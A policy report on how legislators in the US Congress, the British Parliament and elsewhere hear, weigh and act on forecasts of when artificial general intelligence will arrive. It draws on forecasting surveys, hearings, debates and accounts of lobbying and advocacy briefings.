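# How legislators see near-term forecasts of advanced AI, and what this makes politically possible

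## Forecasts of advanced AI and the path from a forecast to a law

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual work. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one or a few tasks, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that all AI systems were narrow until a few years ago, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since become more and more general. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable people across most intellectual work.

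A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People in the field call a timeline short if it puts substantial probability on AGI within about five years. Some heads of AI companies and some forecasting groups now hold short timelines, while other well-informed people expect AGI decades from now. A law that takes four years to write, pass and bring into force might take effect too late if the short timelines are right, but well before AGI if it is decades away.

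### How a definition moves the date

Forecasters do not agree on what AGI means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Under one, AGI must do most economically valuable work at a human level. Under another, it must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers then checked it.

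The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades, as a long-running survey by the research group AI Impacts shows. The latest round went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,580 of them gave usable answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, reports that they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2098.

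The survey's dates for tasks and occupations, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should be able to fill every occupation, and the dates should be close together. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the way of asking explain part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports a large gap in the 2023 round, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. One legislator could hear "AI researchers expect this by 2042" and another "AI researchers expect this by 2098", and both would have heard an accurate account of the same survey.

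Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of anyone who cares to make one, runs an easier and a harder question on AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the easier one, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation;
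- score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

The harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and to have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car. Metaculus now labels the easier target "weakly general AI" but called it "artificial general intelligence" in an early version of the question, so an old headline about "AGI on Metaculus" may refer to the easier target.

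Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and from measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. This matters for legislation because a law on dangerous capabilities has to be ready when the capability first exists, whereas a law on unemployment can wait for signs of economic effects. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

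### Four forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions). Metaculus pools the forecasts of some 1,900 volunteers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, revised its forecasts in November, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain the change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a personal forecast, not a company target. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares it with his earlier ones, and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) adds his definition.

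| Forecast | What has to exist | Central estimate | Spread | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
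| Metaculus, harder question, October | One system that passes the two-hour Turing test and has general robotic skill, among other criteria | November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 | None |
| Metaculus, easier question, October | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 | 25% by September 2026, 75% by November 2029 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Not stated as a range of years | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
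| Hassabis, October, in Tom's Guide | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No probability given | None stated |

The October figures for the easier Metaculus question put a quarter of the probability before late September 2026, a date that had already passed. This is possible because, under the question's early rules, the arrival date is the day developers first publicly describe a system that judges later accept. Forecasters can therefore put weight on the chance that a qualifying system is already out.

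The definitions explain some of the gap between 2050 and 2028. The expert panel's definition is very demanding, since AGI would not have arrived if there were even one occupation AI could not do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. But the panel also answered in spring, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

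That evidence came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. In August the member of the AI Futures team who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. By November every forecaster on the team thought it likely in 2027. This large revision rests mainly on one rough estimate, and Lifland and colleagues say they published in haste and may have made modelling errors.

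Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the whole approach. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real research tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. His argument has some merit, because benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that can be marked automatically. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters of the past 18 months expected too little progress.

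Hassabis's forecast has also changed quickly. In December 2025 he still spoke of five to ten years. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously. According to Inc. Russia, his colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. That is more useful to a listener than "two to three years" because it also gives the chance that AGI will not arrive by then.

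### What a median hides

A full forecast of AGI gives the probability that it will have arrived by each year. The median, the year in which that probability reaches 50%, is a convenient summary but omits most of this information. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the same answers implied a 10% chance by 2027. A legislator who hears only the median will think of AGI as a problem for their successors.

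Conditions get lost too. The expert panel's 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel gave those futures 80%. To get the plain chance of AGI by a given year, one has to multiply:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given AGI before 2100)

That gives 20% for 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% for 2050 and 60% for 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls roughly in the late 2050s, several years after the headline number. This is only an approximation, because the medians of two separate questions may not combine this way. By the same calculation, a panel known for long timelines sees about a one-in-five chance of a very demanding kind of AGI within thirteen years.

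The AI Futures Project's forecast, by contrast, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the project wants one. If governments imposed a slowdown and AGI came late, the delay would not count against the forecast. Critics could still call the forecast a false alarm, and nobody could easily prove them wrong.

Finally, a median doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted in October. About 22% of them thought that AGI already existed, under a definition that required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to be strong evidence of when AGI will arrive, but it suggests how easily a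 legislator can find a qualified witness for almost any date.

### From a forecast to a binding duty

Between a published forecast and a law that obliges anyone to do anything lie several steps, and a forecast can fail at each.

1. A forecaster publishes a forecast. It may never leave a small technical readership.
2. A legislator hears it. Hundreds of other subjects compete for the same hours, and staff pass on only a fraction of what reaches the office.
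3. The legislator believes it to some degree. Experts who contradict one another can keep that degree low, as can a source with a product to sell.
4. The legislator gives it priority, which means a place on the agenda, the short list of problems that get serious attention at a given time. A budget deadline or a war can take that place.
5. The legislator backs a bill. Even a convinced legislator may see no remedy worth its cost.
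6. The bill passes. Its opponents need to win at only one of the points where a bill can die.
7. Its duties take effect. A late starting date, a slow regulator, a lawsuit or a later statute can postpone them or cancel them.

A bill's lead time is the time from its introduction until its duties first take effect. If AGI timelines are short, this may be longer than the time left until AGI.

People who expect AGI soon do not all want strict laws soon, though people often treat steps 3 to 5 as a single step. Hassabis and the AI Futures Project forecast similar dates for AGI but favor different policies. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Hassabis, as Free Press Journal reports, argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better and holds that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Similarly, a legislator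 can take AI very seriously because of its effects on children or jobs without having a view on when AGI will come.

Sarma and colleagues give another reason why belief in a forecast often doesn't lead to action. A decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They suggest that governments treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, which the planners prepare for because it is plausible and grave, without first agreeing on its probability. If legislators worked this way, step 3 would matter much less, because they could act on a date that most of them doubted. Some bills don't depend on the forecast at all. A law against fraud or for child safety may bind the makers of the most capable systems even if nobody who voted for it expects AGI.

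### How a bill becomes law

In the US Congress, a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither and go no further. A bill that gets through committee needs time on the floor, which the majority party's leaders largely control. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up a vote by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Since one party seldom holds 60 seats, an ordinary bill on AI needs support from both. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule, but they must be limited to taxes and spending.

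Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely does. Any bill not finished by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again. Sponsors therefore often try to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. State legislatures follow a similar process, with a governor in place of the president, but in most of them the minority has no tool as strong as the Senate filibuster.

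Where the government leads parliament, as in the United Kingdom, it largely decides which bills pass. The prime minister and most of the cabinet sit in the House of Commons, where they usually command a majority and control most of the timetable. A bill that the government wants will normally pass, although the unelected House of Lords can amend it and can delay most bills by about a year. A bill that the government does not want rarely gets enough debating time to pass. The main hurdle is therefore getting ministers to include a bill in the legislative programme. For a forecast to lead to a law, a handful of ministers have to find it persuasive, and the beliefs of the typical member of parliament matter less than they would in Congress. A government without a secure majority has to bargain more widely.

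The European Union combines features of both. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on the text before it becomes law.

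## What legislators say and believe about when advanced AI will arrive

Under any of these procedures, a forecast can influence a law only if some of the people involved have heard it and find it credible. There is little evidence on whether they do. No published survey appears to have asked members of parliament, state legislators or congressional staff when they expect AGI, though unpublished polls may exist. The evidence comes from surveys on related questions, two attempts to sort members of Congress by their public statements, a survey of national security officials that did ask for dates, and remarks in hearings and debates.

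### Surveys that leave out the date

In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, YouGov polled 108 members of the British House of Commons about AI for the network Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% of the MPs felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. YouGov also asked about jobs, fairness, the speed of developments, the competence of regulators and particular uses of AI, but Appraise does not list an arrival date among the topics. With so few respondents, the percentages could be off by about nine points either way. About half of the House's members have also changed since then, at the general election of July 2024.

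A larger American survey has the same gap. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% over that year. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

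For the nearer future, the researchers asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, so an official who expected AGI in 2027 could have given the same answers as one who expected it in 2049. Of the officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% did not feel well enough informed to make them. The officials had become more worried and more willing to regulate, but the results don't show whether they had also come to expect AGI sooner.

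A pollster could easily ask a whole parliament when it expects advanced AI, at very little cost, by using a pair of questions from *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public. Respondents first said whether AI development would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who answered yes then chose a period, from "in less than 1 year" to "in more than 20 years". Anyone who thought it would never happen could say so. Another pair of questions, on superintelligence, works less well because it asks about superintelligent machines "that become impossible for humans to control". Someone who expects superintelligence but thinks people will keep control of it has to answer no.

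### What members of Congress say in public

The closest thing to a census of Congress's views on advanced AI is an independent analyst's project that cost a few hundred dollars. The analyst used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China dominated their thinking. The analyst compared these scores with a measure of each member's position on the left-right spectrum.

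The search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the others, the analyst judged that roughly 20 took AGI seriously and named 21, about 4% of Congress. Ten are Republicans, ten are Democrats, and one is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats. Left and right did not differ visibly on AGI, but they differed somewhat on the other scores. Most of the members who worried most about humanity were Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to treat AI purely as a race against China.

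The analyst printed a quotation beside 20 of the 21 names, so a reader can check what the models counted as taking AGI seriously. By a strict reading, only four of the quotations concern AGI, superintelligence or a machine more intelligent than people:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, was preparing an "AGI Safety Act".
- Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, suggested that AGI might be the finish line of the AI race.
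- Jill Tokuda, a Democratic representative from Hawaii, asked about an AGI that no state controls.
- Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, expects to see a new species more intelligent than our own "in our lifetime".

The other 16 are less clearly connected to AGI. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative from Kentucky, said that winning the contest over AI was as important as the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency. He could believe that without having any opinion on AGI, or while thinking it impossible. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create pandemics, but that may not require AGI. Eric Burlison, a Republican representative from Missouri, said AI would likely be one of the century's most consequential technologies, and many people who expect AGI late or never would agree.

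None of the 20 quotations contains a year. Apart from Sherman's reference to his lifetime, two come closest to giving a timeline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said AI will become vastly more powerful "in a few years", and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said the future is already here. Neither specified a level of capability that anyone could later check.

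The analyst's ratings rest on longer notes, and some members had said more elsewhere. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, complained about people in the industry who dismiss the risk and call AGI very distant. He didn't want them to reassure him. But the quotations suggest the scoring model gave credit for almost any strong language about AI's importance. The analyst spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy. A better test would have two people score the same members independently and report how often they agreed.

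### Why the parties divide on AI but not on AGI

In 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, used members' public statements and proposed bills to sort Congress by attitude towards AI. She found enough material to classify 256 members, just under half of Congress, as generally positive, generally critical, or mixed. (The party totals she gives add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans she classified were positive and fewer than 15% were critical, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

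Mathur mostly measured what members want the government to do about AI, not how capable they expect it to become, so her result need not contradict the analyst's finding that AGI does not divide the parties. She usually classed members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which aims to preserve state regulation of AI. She usually classed them as positive if they had argued for deregulation, as the Republican senator Mike Lee did in an article on easier permits for AI infrastructure. Democrats and Republicans disagree about regulation in many industries, not only AI. Under Mathur's rules, a Republican who expects AGI within three years and wants America to build it first would be in the same group as one who regards AI as ordinary software and wants fewer rules for it. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon whom Mathur cites as a critic,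 was objecting to what the executive branch could do to people's privacy.

Local officials divided in much the same way. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. In 2023, 84% of the Democrats and 68% of the Republicans favoured regulation, and Democrats were consistently more supportive of specific measures. The party split in Congress is therefore poor evidence about timelines, and a member's place in Mathur's database does not show when, or whether, that member expects AGI.

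Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether she had sorted them correctly. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their press staff called and wrote to object that "critical" oversimplified the member's nuanced view, which included support for innovation. She moved these members to the mixed group. They make up about 9% of the Democrats in the database, so without the objections the critical share of Democrats would have been close to 70%. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive rather than mixed. The final percentages therefore partly reflect how members wish to appear.

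### Dates from national security officials

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked current and former officials, military officers, and academic and technical experts when they expected advanced AI to arrive. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of the 111 people who completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

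Few of the survey's respondents were legislators, and possibly none were. Of the roughly 97 respondents with government experience, 17% (about 16 people) had worked in Congress, a category that covers members, their staff and the agencies that support them. The researchers do not count members separately. The survey is therefore evidence about people who advise legislators, testify to them and carry out their laws.

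The researchers defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (superintelligent) systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for AGI was 2032, with 63% expecting it by then and 80% by 2035. The median for the transition from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought it would never happen. The median of respondents' individual gaps between the two was five years, which need not match the six years between the medians.

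The 80% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The researchers asked each respondent for the years by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and 80% of respondents gave a 50% year of 2035 or earlier. Many of them would still have given AGI a substantial chance of arriving later. Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year that came after the 50% year, and the researchers kept only the middle year from these answers. A fair number of respondents therefore seem to have had trouble expressing a timeline as probabilities, even though they were experienced officials who had agreed to a long survey on AI.

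The security officials' median of 2032 is 18 years earlier than the 2050 forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite the AI Futures Project and the easier Metaculus question, which sets a much lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. The expert panel also had a far more detailed definition, whereas the security officials had to decide for themselves what "human-level" meant. This difference probably explains some of the 18-year gap.

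How respondents were chosen probably explains some of it too. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose such work. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, whose public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A typical legislator would probably give later dates or no date at all.

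The respondents gave similar dates but disagreed about policy. Asked about the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards or strongly prioritised safety, and 29% leaned towards or strongly prioritised speed. They split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for making policy.

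Summaries can distort such results before they reach legislators. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch event for the institute's newsletter. It quotes an expert on biological risk as saying that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons, and that 33% thought it would within two to three years. In the full report, 33% thought AI already did so and 37% thought it would within two to three years, for a total of 70%. The percentages come from an optional section that 25 people answered, so each person counts for about four percentage points.

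The newsletter contains another similar error. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as telling the audience that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In the full report, the median respondent put the probability at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Both errors make the respondents seem more certain of danger than they were. A busy congressional aide would be more likely to read the newsletter than the full report, which is roughly 90 pages long.

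### Hearings and debates

In June 2025 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told members that powerful AI, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected some of the members' remarks. Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that no AI system, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe". Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about AI that does its own AI research. Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions.

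These members came from both parties and clearly took advanced AI seriously, but none of the remarks that Transformer collected contains a date. The prominent date at the hearing came from a witness whose company builds the technology. Tokuda referred to the written testimony of another witness, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI advocacy group, before asking about an AGI that no state controls. Her question is good evidence that she thought his warning deserved attention, but weaker evidence that she agreed with it. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, a view he could hold whatever timeline he expected.

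The committee's subject also shaped the discussion, most of which concerned the race with China. Transformer said that members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but conceded that this might be wishful thinking. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI.

Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently announced that it would limit access to its Mythos model because the model could break into computer systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report on the website of Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a discussion that soon turned to fears of catastrophe. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering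 our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI would kill them, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Two members mentioned periods of time, but neither was predicting AGI. Min said that people would start to feel AI's effects in their districts "very soon" and that he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not think ahead. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was talking about the consequences of inaction when he said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place and imagined the house on fire ten years later.

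Much of the roundtable dealt with existing problems, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography and energy use. Burlison, whom the independent analyst had listed among the members who take AGI seriously, marvelled at a company's use of AI in its factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Little in these remarks suggests that he expects AGI soon, though they don't prove the listing wrong. The two meetings also can't establish a trend, because they involved different committees and members and followed different news.

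In the British House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it thought superintelligence would be developed (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years" and asked when the government would regulate. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked what the government was doing to help small British AI companies win contracts.

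In this short exchange, a possibility that some experts took seriously became a general expectation, four years became two, and the subject shifted from superintelligence to AGI. Ranger's range includes 2042, the date for tasks in the AI Impacts survey, and Leong's 2030 is close to the central estimate for Metaculus's harder question. Nobody in the chamber pointed out that these forecasts use different definitions. Berger's early date supported her case for regulation, and Ranger's later one supported his case for putting business first. A listener could not have told whether either peer had chosen a date to suit the argument. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was preparing its own forecast, Leong answered with figures on spending.

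In a written answer two weeks earlier, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the British technology department, had avoided giving dates. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as writing that there was considerable debate and uncertainty around AGI, but the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". A government can defend that position whichever forecast turns out to be right, and can hold it for years without committing to a bill.

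### How far a statement reveals a belief

Legislators have reasons to sound more convinced than they are. A striking warning attracts press coverage and can help a member's bill. Members who want money for chips, power stations or defence can strengthen their case by describing a race to superintelligence. Legislators may also repeat a witness's claim without having had time to examine it. A speech carries much less political risk than a vote, and a member who predicts catastrophe in ten years will rarely have to answer for it.

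They also have reasons to sound less convinced than they are. AGI still strikes many people as science fiction. When Sanders said that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought, he evidently expected some of his audience to find it outrageous. Members may not want to alienate an industry that is spending heavily on elections, or to speak about a subject they feel they do not understand. Some may be franker in private briefings than on the record. Silence is especially hard to interpret, because the 151 members without substantial quotations could include people who expect AGI by 2030, people who think it absurd and people who have never considered it.

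Min's case shows how much the setting can matter. Mathur first classed him as critical because he had warned of a revolution. When she told his office, he sent NOTUS a statement in which he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and spoke of being thoughtful and proactive about its challenges. He may well expect both great benefits and serious unrest from AI, but a researcher who had only the April remark would describe his views differently from one who had only the later statement.

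A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. The number of members who privately take AGI seriously can be estimated as

believers = (members listed × share listed correctly) ÷ share of believers who have spoken publicly

If only half of the analyst's 21 names belong on the list and every believer has spoken in public, there are about 10 believers in Congress. If all 21 names belong but only one believer in five has spoken, there are 105. Nobody has measured either share, and both sets of assumptions are plausible, so the public record cannot rule out either number. Even a reliable count would not show when these members expect AGI.

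Drafting a bill takes staff time and invites opposition, so Krishnamoorthi's work on an AGI Safety Act is better evidence of his priorities than a speech or a single question at a hearing would be. But even a bill is evidence of a policy preference, not of when its sponsor expects AGI to arrive. To find that out, someone would have to give legislators a fixed definition of AGI, ask them in confidence for probabilities by year, and ask separately which policies they would support.

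## How forecasts reach legislators and what makes them credible

Few legislators are likely to read the original text of an AGI forecast. They hear a version of it from a company executive, a scientist, an aide, a campaigner or a newspaper, and they may weigh it against their own experience with a chatbot. That version usually omits the forecast's probabilities and its definition of AGI, leaving only a date or a warning. Legislators then have to decide how far to trust whoever passed it on.

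### Company executives and their access to government

Executives, who give some of the shortest timelines, have many chances to share them with politicians. Some testify in public, as Jack Clark of Anthropic did to a House committee in June 2025. Many more conversations take place in ministers' offices. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used official British disclosures to count ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters. The technology department, which leads on AI, held 314 of these, about five a week.

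In that department's AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry voices together had 28. The ratio is approximate, because 8.7 times 28 is about 244, not the 314 given for industry, so the post apparently counts some meetings in different ways. The disclosures leave out special advisers' meetings, informal contacts and the work of companies' own government-relations teams. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings. The post was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they declare this as a conflict of interest.

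The count doesn't show what anyone said. A company may have talked about data centres or copyright, with no mention of AGI. The authors accept that seeing companies is part of a minister's job and is not in itself evidence of undue influence. But ministers largely control which British bills pass, and any AGI forecast they hear in a meeting is much more likely to come from a company than from an independent critic of the company's claims.

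Companies employ lobbyists to talk to members of Congress and their aides. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes another advocate's figures for 2024: 126 federal lobbyists for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. The total of 299 overstates the lobbying on AI, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also lobby on tax, competition and many other issues.

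### Scientists, staff and the press

Scientists sometimes disagree with executives in front of legislators. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned about the dangers of AGI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the senators that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence". They could both be right, because Altman was talking about danger and Marcus about timing. But to a senator who wanted to know whether to act soon, the testimony of these two distinguished witnesses would still have suggested different answers.

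Scientists also reach politicians through documents that other people pass on or cite. In 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Campaigners now take the list of signatories to meetings. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, would be catastrophic. Neither the 2023 statement nor Kyle's remark includes a date.

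Legislators have few staff to sort through all this. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Hardly anyone in such an office has time to compare definitions of AGI. Congressional offices are larger, but the advocate whom García Martínez quotes on lobbyists met a member in February 2025 who did not know that people cannot readily interpret the inner workings of language models. Two months later, the head of a district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data centre is. These anecdotes come from someone arguing for more advocacy and are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

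Politicians also see forecasts in the press, which gives them a sense of what the public cares about. García Martínez usually brings recent articles to meetings, and more often than not the parliamentarian asks to keep them. An article can persuade a politician that voters are worried about AI even if its forecast is poor. It is also likely to give one striking year rather than a range, because a range makes a weak headline.

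### What an advocate saw in briefings

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) gives the fullest description of how parliamentarians respond to claims about advanced AI. It covers García Martínez's briefings with more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about a third sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. By February 2026 the number of introductory briefings had reached 140, including 14 with staff alone.

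She estimates that 80–85% of those she met in the first period were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for a simple task, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the wider debate. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones", a view she says was relatively common. People who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by how well it did, but she doesn't think even they grasped what AGI would mean.

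A legislator's own experience with AI is vivid but can mislead in either direction. Someone who tries an old or free version once, with a careless question, learns little about what the most capable systems can do. A good AI-written speech is weak evidence that AGI is near, since writing in a politician's style is one narrow task. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. If she is right, legislators are responding to how impressive something looks, even though a backflip is almost no evidence of when machines will match people at intellectual work.

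Some parliamentarians suspected that executives were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She usually replies that scientists with no company to promote have given similar warnings, that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She opens with the 2023 statement for the same reason. If she told a parliamentarian on her own authority that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it, but when people see a page of famous signatories, they want to know why those signatories are worried.

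García Martínez reports that one parliamentarian accepted that a company might build a dangerous system but assumed that its board would stop the project, since "that is what boards are for". This is a single remark, so it is unclear how many others think the same, but it shows how someone could believe a short timeline and still see no reason for a law. García Martínez would have gained nothing by offering that person a more precise date, and had to ask instead whether boards always prevent harm.

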